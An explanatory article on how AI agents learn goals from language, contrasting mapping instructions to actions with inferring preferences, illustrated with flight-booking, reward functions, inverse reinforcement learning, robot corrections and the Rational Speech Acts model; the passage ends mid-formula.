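# Learning goals from language: following instructions and inferring preferences

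## What instructions, descriptions and corrections tell an agent

Learning goals from language is the area of artificial intelligence research that studies how a machine can work out what a person wants from what the person says. The machine may be a robot, a booking assistant or a language model, and researchers call it an agent if it observes its surroundings and chooses actions. For example, a traveller might tell a booking assistant, "I'd like the JetBlue flight." The assistant follows the instruction by booking that flight from today's list. The request may also reveal a liking for JetBlue, which would matter if the traveller let the assistant choose from a new list next week. Or it may reveal very little, perhaps because the list held only one JetBlue flight and the airline's name was the shortest way to identify it.

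The example comes from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022), which collected requests of this kind from people playing a flight-booking game. The conclusion an assistant should draw from such a request depends on what the traveller wants, so an exact way of writing down preferences is helpful.

### Policies and reward functions

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. A reward function scores outcomes or actions by how much the person wants them. An assistant that follows the policy "book JetBlue" cannot choose a flight on a day when JetBlue does not fly, but it could still rank the available flights if it had the traveller's reward function.

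Researchers usually state the agent's problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the actions open to the agent, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function. A robot carrying coffee across a kitchen is an example, since each movement changes where it is and so what it can do next. In the one-step version, called a contextual bandit, the agent sees a set of options, picks one and receives the reward, and its choice doesn't affect the next set of options. Choosing a flight from a list is an example. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, use a bandit in which a guide advises tourists on which mushrooms to pick. They prefer the one-step setting because it separates learning what someone values from planning a long sequence of actions.

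The usual reward function in this literature is linear. The designer describes each action *a* by a list of features, φ(a), and gives each feature a weight. The reward is then

r(a) = w · φ(a),

which means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. Suppose a flight has three features, each either 1 or 0: whether it is a JetBlue flight, whether it is cheap, and whether it is nonstop. A traveller has the weights w = (2, 1, 0). A full-price nonstop JetBlue flight has the features (1, 0, 1), so its reward is 2×1 + 1×0 + 0×1 = 2. A cheap Delta flight with one stop scores 1, and a full-price American flight with one stop scores 0. The traveller wants JetBlue.

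In this scheme, the weights are the preferences, so learning the preferences means estimating the weights. This simplification cannot represent a traveller who minds a stop only when flying with children, unless the designer adds a feature for that combination. The list of features may also be wrong from the start. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) addresses this problem in robotics by keeping the linear reward but letting people change the features by talking to the robot.

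### Four kinds of utterance

An instruction names an action or task to carry out, such as "Book the nine o'clock JetBlue flight." In the mushroom study, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues treat an instruction as a partial policy, which determines the agent's choice only when the named action is available. Their literal listener, a simulated agent that takes words at face value, picks at random when the named mushroom is missing from the patch.

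In a description, the speaker says what is good or bad without naming an action, such as "I hate changing planes." The literal listener in the mushroom study responds to a description by discarding every set of weights that conflicts with it. The remark about planes is relevant to every future list that has both nonstop flights and flights with stops. It may not settle today's choice, because it doesn't determine the other weights.

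A correction responds to the agent's behaviour and specifies how that behaviour should change. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone who finds a cleaning robot charging in the kitchen and tells it, "You should have gone to the living room." A critique is written feedback on a finished output or attempt, used to improve the next attempt or to train the model. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), offers the example "Step 3 has an error; try dividing by 2, not 4." The survey sorts language feedback by when it takes effect. A language model that reads this critique and tries again improves only that answer. If developers instead turn a judgement about its answers into training data, they change the model itself, which affects everything it does afterwards.

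One sentence can combine several of these functions. In the robotics paper on editing features, a person shouts, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" This corrects the robot's path, but the robot can also learn from it that laptops matter and guess why. If it guesses that liquid damages electronics, the same reasoning covers a phone on the table. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, has a reviewer state in one sentence what was wrong with a step, then write "Instead:" and the correct action, so each critique ends with an instruction. The travellers recorded by Lin and colleagues combined functions without being prompted to. One asked for "one stop that is short", which identifies a flight and reveals part of the traveller's preferences.

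How people divide their words among these jobs depends on the task. Sumers, Ho and colleagues paired 208 participants in a game where a learner steered a robot to collect coloured shapes and a teacher, who alone could see what each shape was worth, typed whatever seemed useful. A classifier found praise or blame such as "Good job" in 63% of episodes, descriptions in 34%, and statements of what the learner should have done in only 6%. The researchers attribute the low last figure to the game, in which spelling out the best route was harder than saying which shapes were valuable, so it doesn't show that people rarely tell agents what to do. Still, a learner that understood only commands could not have used most of what these teachers typed.

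The same study describes how a learner can use these messages as evidence about weights. The learner reduces each message to a sentiment, positive or negative, and the set of features it is about. "Good job" is about the features of whatever the learner just collected, "Top left would have been better" is about the objects in the top left corner, and "I think Yellow is bad" is about yellow. The learner then looks for weights on those features that predict the sentiments it has received. If this method were applied to flights, "Great choice" after a nonstop JetBlue booking would raise the estimated weights on both JetBlue and nonstop, while "I love JetBlue" would raise only the weight on JetBlue.

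### Inferring preferences from choices

Researchers were inferring preferences from behaviour alone long before anyone applied such methods to free conversation. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that earns a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from observed or requested actions.

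To do this the learner needs an assumption about how wants lead to choices. The simplest is that people always take the best option, but people slip, so most researchers assume noisy choice instead:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × reward).

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so each option's probability is its exponential divided by the total for all the options, which makes the probabilities add up to one. β sets how reliably the person picks what they want. For the three flights above, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, setting β = 1 gives the JetBlue flight a 67% chance, the Delta flight 24% and the American flight 9%. At β = 3 the JetBlue flight gets 95%. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) show in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that when β is very large, the model becomes a rule that the chosen option must score at least as high as every alternative.

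The learner uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward function from the observed choice. It multiplies its prior belief in each candidate reward function by the probability of that choice under that candidate, then rescales the results so they sum to one.

Jeon and colleagues argue that the same calculation applies to much more than picking from a list. A person who switches a robot off could have left it running, so they have shown that they prefer the robot standing still to whatever it was about to do. A person who says "Avoid the rug" has chosen those words over others they might have said, and the words correspond to all the routes that keep off the rug. Once the learner has translated a remark or gesture into robot behaviour, it can treat that remark or gesture as one more noisy choice.

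### Why actions leave preferences undetermined

The table gives the rewards two travellers would get from today's list and from next week's. The loyalist has the weights used so far, (2, 1, 0), and cares most about flying JetBlue. The hurried traveller has the weights (0, 1, 2) and cares most about avoiding stops.

| Flight | Features (JetBlue, cheap, nonstop) | Loyalist | Hurried traveller |
|---|---|---|---|
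| Today: JetBlue, nonstop, full price | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Today: Delta, one stop, cheap | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Today: American, one stop, full price | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Next week: JetBlue, one stop, full price | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Next week: Delta, nonstop, full price | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 2 |

The loyalist and the hurried traveller both take the JetBlue flight today, but next week they want opposite things. Suppose there is also a bargain hunter with weights (0, 2, 1), and the assistant starts out thinking the three are equally likely. After it sees the JetBlue booking, with β = 1, the probability it gives the bargain hunter drops from 33% to 16%, and the other two rise to 42% each. A thousand more bookings from the same list would not help it tell those two apart, because their scores match for every flight on the list. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability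 in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note more generally that several reward functions can fit the data equally well even when the data are unlimited.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, doesn't change which policy is best. Under noisy choice, doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling β. They also note that a person who is indifferent to everything could behave in any way, so no behaviour can rule indifference out. The ambiguity in the table matters because two plausible explanations of the person's choices agree so far but will disagree later. Amin and Singh prove that a learner can remove this kind of ambiguity by watching the person act in further,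 well-chosen environments, and that it needs only a few if it can design them freely. In the flight example, one booking of next week's JetBlue flight would move the odds between the loyalist and the hurried traveller from even to about seven to one. But their proof assumes that the person always acts optimally, and a booking assistant can't design the lists of flights it gets from airlines.

Physical corrections have the same weakness. When someone pushes a robot's arm aside, the push changes many features of the motion at once, and the robot cannot tell which of them prompted it. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, avoid this by keeping the robot's motion fixed while the person moves an object in the scene, so that only the moved object can explain the edit. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*,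 uses the timing of the correction, since when a person steps in is also evidence about what they value.

Language can also supply information about preferences that a choice leaves out, but only with a further assumption about how people choose their words. The traveller said "the JetBlue flight" when "the nonstop flight" would have identified the same seat. This suggests loyalty to the airline if people tend to mention what matters to them, but it doesn't favour either explanation if they simply use the handiest label.

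The assumption about how people choose actions is also unreliable. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), inverse reinforcement learning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that trains chatbots on people's judgements of their answers, both follow rational choice theory in assuming that people act roughly to maximise a reward. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) accept that every such model will be partly wrong. People weigh delays and risks in ways the standard formulas leave out. Skalse and Abate ask whether a small error in the model produces a small or a large error in the inferred reward.

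### Two meanings of "works in a new environment"

Instruction grounding means mapping words to the objects, tasks and actions they refer to in the current situation, as when the assistant connects "the JetBlue flight" with one row of today's list. Preference inference is the separate skill of estimating the person's reward function from what they say and do.

A new environment is a situation, such as a different scene or set of options, that was absent when the person spoke or when developers trained the agent. Instruction grounding succeeds in a new environment if the agent carries out the instruction there. For example, a robot that learned "put the mug on the shelf" in one kitchen should be able to do it in another kitchen with a different mug. For preference inference, success means choosing well when nobody says anything. Lin and colleagues test this with sets of flights that come with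 no request.

An agent can pass one test and fail the other. An agent that only follows instructions, even perfectly, has no basis for choosing a flight when the traveller says nothing. One that estimates her tastes very well may overrule her the one time she asks to fly American because a colleague is on board. The skills are also connected, since an agent that mistakes which flight she meant will then draw conclusions about her tastes from a choice she never made.

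Researchers hold four positions on how an agent should learn from language: map it to actions, infer preferences from it, turn it into an objective written as code or text, or train directly on critiques. They disagree about whether robots trained to follow instructions act on the words or on the scene in front of them, and whether a correction is an order that applies only at that moment or evidence about the goal. They also disagree about how broadly an agent should apply one remark, given how many decisions the speaker expects it to make afterwards, and whether an agent that may have misread the speaker should obey, infer what the speaker wants, or ask.

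## The case for mapping language to actions

A traveller who says "Book the nine o'clock JetBlue flight" has already chosen her flight. On one view of learning from language, the assistant should find that flight and book it without trying to infer her reasons. Lin and colleagues, whose own method infers preferences, describe a long line of research that takes this approach. Each system interprets an utterance only in the situation that prompted it and produces one sequence of actions.

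The main advantage is that the person stays in charge and can check the result at once. She can see whether the ticket is for the nine o'clock JetBlue flight and, if it isn't, complain before the plane leaves. A guess about her tastes is much harder to check, and an assistant that books only what she names makes no such guess. If an assistant mistakes a hurried traveller for one loyal to the airline, nothing may look wrong until it buys the wrong ticket next week.

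The drawback is that the user has to keep giving instructions. This matters little to someone standing next to a robot arm, who can see what it is doing and tell it what to do next, but it matters more to someone who wants an assistant to rebook a cancelled flight while she is asleep. The case for mapping language to actions is also stronger when commands are complete. Lin and colleagues point out that earlier work on learning from commands mostly used sentences like "go to the red door", which fully describe the goal and leave little to infer about the speaker's wishes.

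### From parsers to imitation

Early systems translated a command into a formal plan, which a separate program then carried out. Stefanie Tellex and colleagues built such a system in 2011 for robots that navigate and move objects. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) describes how the system used a statistical model to link each phrase of a command to an object, a place or a sequence of states. In "put the mug on the shelf", for example, "the mug" would match an object, "on the shelf" a place, and "put" a sequence of states that ends with the mug in that place. The system needed a structured description of the robot's surroundings and training data that specified what individual phrases referred to.

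Cui, Shivakumar and colleagues (2023), in *No, to the Right*, say the parser-based systems were highly reliable on a limited range of tasks. But engineers had to hand-write every basic motion a parser could call on, and these motions were brittle, so the approach was hard to extend to messier jobs.

Imitation learning removes the formal plan. A person steers the robot through a task while a computer records what the robot senses and does, and developers then train a policy to reproduce those actions. The training objective is to

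maximise Σ log π(a | o, l),

where o is the robot's observation, l is the instruction, a is the action the person demonstrated, and π(a | o, l) is the probability the policy gives that action. The sum runs over every training example. If the policy gives the demonstrated action a probability of 0.9, the example contributes log 0.9, or about −0.11. At a probability of 0.1 it contributes −2.30. Training therefore changes the policy most where it considers the demonstrated action unlikely.

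Robot actions are often continuous quantities such as joint angles, so developers commonly minimise the distance between predicted and demonstrated actions. Minimising the squared distance is equivalent to maximising the log probability of the demonstrated actions if the policy's errors follow a bell curve of fixed width.

In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained a two-armed robot this way. Each training example contained images from four cameras, the robot's current joint positions, the operator's 14 target joint positions, and the current instruction, such as "pour into the bag". The system recorded 50 times a second, so a four-second movement produced 200 examples. Operators said each instruction aloud before carrying it out by remote control, and speech-recognition software transcribed it. The operators also pressed one foot pedal for a new instruction and another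 for a correction. This let the researchers discard the movements just before each correction, which were probably mistakes that the policy would otherwise have copied.

The objective has no term for why the person gave the instruction or whether the task succeeded. The policy learns which movements followed which words in which scenes. Whether the policy works in a new kitchen depends on how well the training data cover different kitchens, mugs and ways of asking.

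### Commands as goals

The command "go to the fruit bowl" describes the same goal in every house, but the route differs. In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) use this example to argue that a robot should learn the goal from the command and work out the route itself. The robot turns the command into a test of whether it has reached the goal, or into a reward function for that one task. It is still following an order, because the reward covers only reaching the fruit bowl, not the person's wider preferences.

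In 2015, James MacGlashan and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to connect English commands to reward functions. According to Fu and colleagues, their method required designers to build a large set of symbols for expressing the rewards. Later researchers used neural networks that could work directly from images.

Bahdanau and colleagues trained two networks together in a small grid world where an agent moves coloured blocks. The first network takes an instruction and a picture of the grid and estimates the probability that the instruction has been satisfied. The second network is the policy, which receives a reward of 1 whenever that estimate exceeds one half. The first network learns from a fixed collection of instructions paired with correct final arrangements, and uses the states the policy reaches as examples of failure.

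This creates a problem once the policy gets good, because the training procedure labels many of its successes as failures. The researchers therefore ranked the attempts by the goal test's score and discarded the highest-scoring ones. They got their best results by using only the lowest-scoring quarter as failures. With that setting, the agent succeeded on 99.5% of instructions such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square, and it did equally well on instructions held out of training. An agent trained on a hand-programmed reward, with an extra reward-prediction task, reached 99.9%.

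The agent did less well on looser instructions, such as making a particular shape out of blocks of one colour. Human judges accepted 58% of its arrangements overall, but the rate was 92% with four blocks on the grid and 24% with eight, where blocks of the wrong colour got in the way. In another experiment, the researchers made red squares immovable after training, and success on instructions involving those squares fell from 98% to 52%. It rose to 69.3% after the policy practised in the altered world with the old goal test as its reward. The goal test was still useful after the change, but practising with it recovered less than half of the loss.

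Fu and colleagues made the most direct comparison between learned rewards and learned policies. They used 1,413 simulated tasks across 76 house layouts, with commands such as "go to the cup" and "move the cup to the bed". Their method assumes that demonstrators follow the noisy-choice rule from inverse reinforcement learning, applied to whole routes. At each step of training, the program computes the best policy under its current reward function and compares the places that policy visits with those the demonstrator visited. It raises the reward for observations that are more common on the demonstrator's routes and lowers it for those more common on the policy's routes. The learned reward depends only on the command, the action and what the agent sees, so the agent can use it in a house with a different layout.

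The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. The "true reward" rows show results for a network trained directly on the correct reward values, which a real developer would not have.

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | Unseen houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| Learned reward, exact planner | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Learned reward, trial and error | 8.0 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
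| True reward, exact planner | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |
| True reward, trial and error | 7.5 | 8.3 | 9.2 |

In unseen houses, the learned reward led to success about four times as often as the cloned policy. However, the exact planner knew in advance how every action would move the agent through the new house, and the cloned policy did not. When an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm had to learn by trial and error instead, the advantage disappeared. Performance also collapsed with the true reward, so the main obstacle there was exploration. An agent moving at random almost never reached the goal and so rarely received the reward. The comparison supports learning rewards when the robot can plan in the new environment. Fu and colleagues themselves say a policy may be preferable when a robot lacks the time to train in a new environment or cannot do so safely.

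In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, Zhou and Small (2020) trained a policy and a reward function together and used a goal-generating model to write new descriptions of recorded routes. They reported large improvements over several earlier methods on a dataset of indoor navigation instructions.

These systems are now mostly of historical interest. For robots, developers have returned to imitation on a much larger scale, using vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA starts from a network already trained on images and text, and learns from demonstrations to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Developers who still want an explicit reward can have a language model write one as code.

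VLAs can be very good at commands phrased in the way they were trained on. In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yin and Zhang (2026) list results on ten simulated tasks set in the same scene. π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, completed 97.6% of trials with the original wording and 71.4% when the instruction was rephrased. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 fell from 98.8% to 76.0%. The physical tasks were identical, so the drop came from the wording alone, but the results don't show how far such policies rely on the words rather than the scene. The tasks also didn't test the models in unfamiliar houses, where Fu and colleagues' cloned policy did badly.

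### Spoken corrections as commands

A person who watches a robot fail can often see what it should do next. On the action-based view, a correction is another command, and engineers have to decide which part of the system it should change.

*Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback* (Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2022) uses language to change a planner's cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed. The planner adds a task cost, such as the distance to the goal, to a basic cost for collisions and awkward joint positions, then looks for movements that keep the total low. It can get stuck behind a box because every way around first takes the arm further from the goal. If a person says "go to the left of the bottle", a network combines those words with a camera image to produce a map of new costs that lead the arm there.

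The type of correction determines how long the new cost lasts. If the correction names an intermediate destination, the planner suspends the original task cost until the arm gets close to that destination, then restores it. If the correction is a constraint, such as "go slower" or "stay away from" an object, the planner keeps the new cost alongside the original one. The network distinguishes the two by marking which locations the new cost covers, and the planner treats a cost that covers every location as a constraint.

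Without corrections, the planner failed on 6.4% of the simulated problems. One correction fixed 81% of those failures and a second raised that to 93%, which increased overall success from 94% to 99%. The planner had the exact coordinates of the goal in these tests. When only the words specified the goal, success fell to 65%. On problems the planner could normally solve, the network followed "stay away" commands 95% of the time but "behind" commands only 20%. With a real arm, it succeeded in 17 of 20 trials with new phrasing and 4 of 10 with commands about unfamiliar objects.

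In one of their demonstrations, a robot was moving dangerously close to some glass containers, and the person told it to "go through the bottom of spam", meaning a tin of Spam on the table. The arm took a safer route, but this approach had only added a cost for the area around the tin, which included nothing about glass being fragile. If someone moved the tin next to the glass, the same command could send the arm towards the containers, so the person would have to watch and choose different words.

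Cui and colleagues gave the person more continuous control. Their system is for someone steering a robot arm with a joystick, for example a wheelchair user with limited mobility. Each movement of the arm needs six numbers, for changes in position and angle, but the joystick supplies only two. The system fills the gap with

a = B z,

where z holds the two joystick values, a holds the six movement values, and B is a table of numbers that the network computes from the latest utterance and, where relevant, from the positions of the robot and nearby objects. After "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", pushing the stick down brings the gripper towards the book. After "tilt down a little bit", pushing it left changes the gripper's angle. If the person lets go of the stick, z is zero and so is the movement.

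The researchers also used GPT-3, an early large language model, to label which utterances depend on the surroundings. "Towards the blue marker" depends on where things are, but "tilt down" means the same wherever the book is. The system therefore ignores object positions when it interprets "tilt down" and can learn the phrase from a single example.

Twelve university students compared this system with the same joystick control without corrections, and with a policy that acted alone after receiving the instruction. Each student attempted three of five desk tasks, such as opening a drawer or watering a plant with marbles standing in for water. The version with corrections did significantly better than both alternatives at grasping objects, moving them and finishing the task, and students preferred it on six of seven survey questions. The result is weaker evidence about autonomous policies in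 general, because the training data included only 50 full demonstrations across all five tasks, far fewer than such policies usually need.

The study also found problems with treating every correction as a new command. The system interpreted each utterance separately, so it could not handle "undo that" or "no, the other way". Some participants gave up on the original instruction and completed most of the task through corrections, moving the arm along one axis at a time. When people said "rotate", some meant from their own point of view and others meant from the robot's.

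Other researchers store corrections so that people needn't repeat them. In *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (2023), a robot represents its plan as code and responds to a correction by either writing a new plan or running another skill. It then extracts knowledge from the exchange and retrieves it for later tasks. For example, a person who asks the robot to put scissors in a drawer might notice a planning error only when it reaches for the scissors before opening the drawer. The stored correction could prevent the same error next time.

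### One model for the steps and another for the movements

A long job such as packing a bag gives a robot many chances to fail. Shi and colleagues divide the work between two policies linked by instructions in ordinary language. Every four seconds, the high-level policy uses the last few seconds of camera images to select an instruction, such as "pick up the sponge". The low-level policy turns that instruction and the current image into joint movements.

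This division lets a spoken correction temporarily replace the high-level policy's instruction. When a person says "stop" and then "move to the left", the low-level policy carries out those words as it would any other command. The system saves the words with the images from that moment and, to allow for human reaction time, from the two seconds before. The researchers later use these pairs to train the high-level policy further, leaving the low-level policy unchanged. No one has to demonstrate the movement again, because the low-level policy can already perform it.

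The researchers tested the robot on packing three objects into a ziploc bag, preparing trail mix and cleaning sweets off a plate. Before any corrections, it packed one object in 65% of trials, two in 20% and all three in none. A single policy trained on the same demonstrations packed one object in 25% of trials and never packed two. Live corrections raised success in bag packing by 25 to 50 percentage points, depending on the stage. After training on the saved corrections, the robot kept most of that benefit without anyone speaking, gaining 20 to 45 points. It had begun to generate instructions such as "open the gripper wider" before trying a grasp again.

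The gains on the other two tasks were smaller, at 15 to 25 points after the extra training. Each condition had only 20 trials, so a 15-point gain means three more successes. The trained robot did almost as well as it did with live human guidance, but even with that guidance its performance was far from perfect. Shi and colleagues conclude that further progress depends mainly on a better low-level policy, since even good instructions fail if the arm can't carry them out.

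The saved corrections are also limited because they don't identify whose preferences they express. For example, people could tell this robot, "I want more M&M's in my trail mix bag." The robot can follow that command for the current bag, but the saved training example pairs the request only with a picture of the bag, so the robot may learn to give the next person extra M&M's too.

The high-level policy's instructions also need to fit what the particular robot can do. Shi and colleagues tried GPT-4V, a general vision-language model, in that role. It gave plausible explanations but misjudged the physical situation. For example, it told the robot to release a sponge that was still mostly outside the bag. A fixed script of instructions also did worse than the trained policy, because it couldn't respond to mistakes.

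More recent two-level systems also check or revise the plans they generate. In 2025 work surveyed by Tayal and colleagues, Kim and colleagues use visual cues to correct ambiguous instructions and replan, while Zhang and colleagues combine a language model's reasoning with checks on what is physically feasible. *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) turns a user's request into a layered plan made of basic robot actions and shows it in simulation. The user can then change the request or correct the plan directly, fixing mistakes before the real robot moves and risks breaking something.

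Tayal and colleagues identify the level of detail in a command as the central difficulty in connecting language to action. "Close the gripper" is a single movement, "go to the kitchen" is one stage of a task, and "make coffee" takes many stages. A two-level system can handle all of these, but as commands get broader, it becomes less accurate to say that the person decides and the agent executes. Someone who asks only for coffee doesn't say which cup to use or how strong to make it, so the robot has to choose.

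## The case for inferring preferences from language

A robot that has learned from earlier requests that someone likes weak coffee can respond well to "make coffee" without asking how strong it should be. Advocates of preference inference want agents to learn this way from ordinary speech. They argue that a request picks out an action, and its wording gives a clue to why the speaker wants that action. If a traveller asks for "the JetBlue flight" rather than "the expensive one", Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the airline matters to her more than the price.

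An agent that infers preferences from language needs fewer instructions. In their guidance to participants, Lin and colleagues described an assistant who knows that Bob hates overnight flights and dislikes rushing to the airport, and so books him a two o'clock JetBlue flight without consulting him. But this assistant is acting on a guess that Bob hasn't checked. Whether that is wise depends on how accurate the guesses are, which depends on whether the agent has a good theory of how people choose their words.

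### How listeners reason about what a speaker didn't say

The theory comes from pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how context affects meaning. If someone says "Alex ate some of the cookies", most listeners conclude that Alex left at least one. The sentence would be literally true if Alex had eaten them all, but then the speaker would probably have said "all". The philosopher Paul Grice explained such conclusions by arguing that listeners expect speakers to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear.

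The Rational Speech Acts model turns this reasoning into a calculation. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, describe a listener who imagines a speaker, who in turn imagines a simpler listener. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, works through the cookie example. Suppose there were four cookies, and the listener initially thinks Alex is equally likely to have eaten any number from zero to four. The speaker can say that Alex ate "none", "some" or "all" of them.

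The simplest participant is the literal listener, who rules out whatever would make the sentence false:

P_literal(m | u) ∝ [u is true of m] × P(m).

Here u is the utterance, m is the number of cookies Alex ate, and P(m) is the listener's prior belief. The bracket equals 1 if u is true of m and 0 if it isn't. After "some", the literal listener gives one, two, three and four cookies a 25% probability each.

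The speaker knows how many cookies Alex ate and prefers sentences that would lead the literal listener to the right number:

P_speaker(u | m) ∝ exp(β × [ln P_literal(m | u) − cost(u)]).

The cost is higher for sentences that are longer or harder to say, and β has the same role as in the noisy-choice rule for actions. Degen sets the cost to 0 and β to 1. If Alex ate all four, the literal listener would assign the right answer probability 1 after hearing "all" and 0.25 after hearing "some". The speaker therefore chooses between them in the ratio 1 to 0.25, saying "all" 80% of the time and "some" 20%. If Alex ate one, two or three, "some" is the only true option.

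The pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to this speaker:

P_pragmatic(m | u) ∝ P_speaker(u | m) × P(m).

| Cookies eaten | Literal listener after "some" | Chance that the speaker says "some" | Pragmatic listener after "some" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 25% | 100% | 31% |
| 2 | 25% | 100% | 31% |
| 3 | 25% | 100% | 31% |
| 4 | 25% | 20% | 6% |

The pragmatic listener thinks that Alex probably left at least one cookie, but isn't certain. If β were 2, the speaker would choose words more carefully, and the chance that Alex ate all four would fall from 6% to 2%. Prior knowledge also matters. If the listener knows that Alex finishes the plate 60% of the time, and the speaker ignores this habit when choosing words, the listener would put the chance that Alex ate all four at 29% after hearing "some".

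The conclusion also depends on what the speaker knows. Goodman and Stuhlmuller (2013) show that listeners may not infer "not all" if the speaker saw only part of the situation. Someone who saw Alex eat two cookies and then left the room would say "some" whatever happened to the rest.

Goodman and Frank describe experiments in which participants divided $100 between possible answers, betting on which word a speaker would use or which object the speaker meant. The model's predictions closely matched the average bets. However, most later research tested listeners, and Goodman and Frank stress that listeners may be too optimistic about how rational speakers are. In one of their examples, a speaker has to identify a friend among three faces. One has a hat and glasses, another only glasses, and the third neither. "My friend has glasses" should be enough to pick out the second, but speakers often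 add "and no hat", perhaps because they don't trust the listener to work it out.

An accurate speaker model matters more for a booking assistant than for a theory of how people listen. A psychologist can explain a listener's mistake with a model that makes the same mistake. But a booking assistant has to infer the traveller's preferences correctly, so its speaker model has to match how travellers talk.

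### Learning from praise, blame and descriptions

To infer preferences, an agent can replace the number of cookies in this calculation with the speaker's reward function. Sumers and colleagues tried a simpler method in their game with coloured shapes. For each comment a teacher typed, their learner looks for weights that satisfy

s = w · f + noise,

where s is the sentiment score, w holds the teacher's weights, and f records how much of the comment concerns each feature. The entries in f add up to one, so a comment about many features has no more influence overall than a comment about one. This is a linear regression, and the learner updates it after every comment.

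The regression can also revise what it learned from an earlier comment. Suppose an assistant books a nonstop JetBlue flight and the traveller says "Great choice", which the software scores as +6. The praise could be for either feature, so f gives each a half. With the prior and noise level that Sumers and colleagues used, the estimated weights for JetBlue and nonstop both rise from 0 to 5.8. The assistant next books a JetBlue flight with a stop, and the traveller's complaint scores −4. The JetBlue weight falls to −3.6. The nonstop weight rises to 14.5, even though the traveller has never mentioned stops, because if she dislikes JetBlue, her earlier praise must have been for the lack of a stop.

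The researchers built three versions of the learner. One, the literal learner, used a standard sentiment tool and a classifier that sorted comments into praise or blame, statements of what the learner should have done, and descriptions. It then used hand-written word lists to match terms such as "magenta" and "violet" to the game's colours.

The pragmatic learner added two assumptions based on Grice's ideas. If a teacher typed only "pink circles", the learner treated this as approval. It also lowered the weights of any features the teacher hadn't mentioned, on the assumption that teachers mention whatever is useful. Both were fixed rules, and the learner did not calculate what else the teacher might have said.

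The third learner was a small neural network that predicted the weights directly from the teacher's words and the objects the learner had just collected. It had only 388 episodes to learn from, so the researchers created more by swapping the colours and shapes in each one.

They then recruited 148 new participants and paired each with one of these learners. The table gives the learners' average scores over ten rounds, as a percentage of the highest possible score. The "recorded comments" column shows how the learners did when they instead received comments from the earlier games between people.

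| Learner | Live teachers | Recorded comments |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 | 30.6 |
| Neural network | 35.0 | 25.3 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 | 38.2 |
| Human | 44.3 | – |

The pragmatic learner came close to human performance even though only the human learners could see their running score. Live teaching became more helpful as the rounds went on, because teachers could respond to their own learner's mistakes. The neural network did better with comments from many teachers than with comments from one. It misread negative descriptions, which were rare in its training data.

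Another test measured how well the pragmatic learner's estimates transferred to 100 other layouts of the game after it had received only one type of comment. It scored 58.2 with descriptions, 50.4 with praise and blame, and 31.7 with statements of what it should have done. This supports the idea that descriptions are more useful in new situations. The last score was low partly because, in this game, those statements all referred to whole clusters of objects, such as the ones in the top left corner, and gave little information about any particular colour or shape.

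The pragmatic learner's success also depended on the setting. The researchers tuned how sharply it lowered the weights of unmentioned features to work well in this game. A traveller may not mention a feature she cares about because it is the same for every flight on today's list, and a learner that lowered that feature's weight would misjudge her preferences.

### Combining the choice of flight with the choice of words

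Sumers and colleagues' teachers commented on what the learner had already done. A traveller booking a flight is instead trying to get the assistant to do something, so some of her words may only be there to identify the right flight. Lin and colleagues built a model that allows for this. They start from Bayes' rule:

P(θ | u, M) ∝ P(u | θ, M) × P(θ).

θ stands for the traveller's weights, u for her utterance and M for today's list of flights. P(u | θ, M) is the speaker model, the agent's assumption about how a person with given preferences chooses words. Lin and colleagues make it a mixture of two reasons for speaking:

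P(u | θ, M) = α × p_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) × p_reward(u | θ).

The p_action term covers a traveller who just wants the right flight today. To calculate it, the program considers each flight on the list, multiplies the probability that she wants that flight by the probability that she would use these words for it, and adds up the results:

p_action(u | θ, M) = Σ p_refer(u | flight, M) × p_opt(flight | θ, M).

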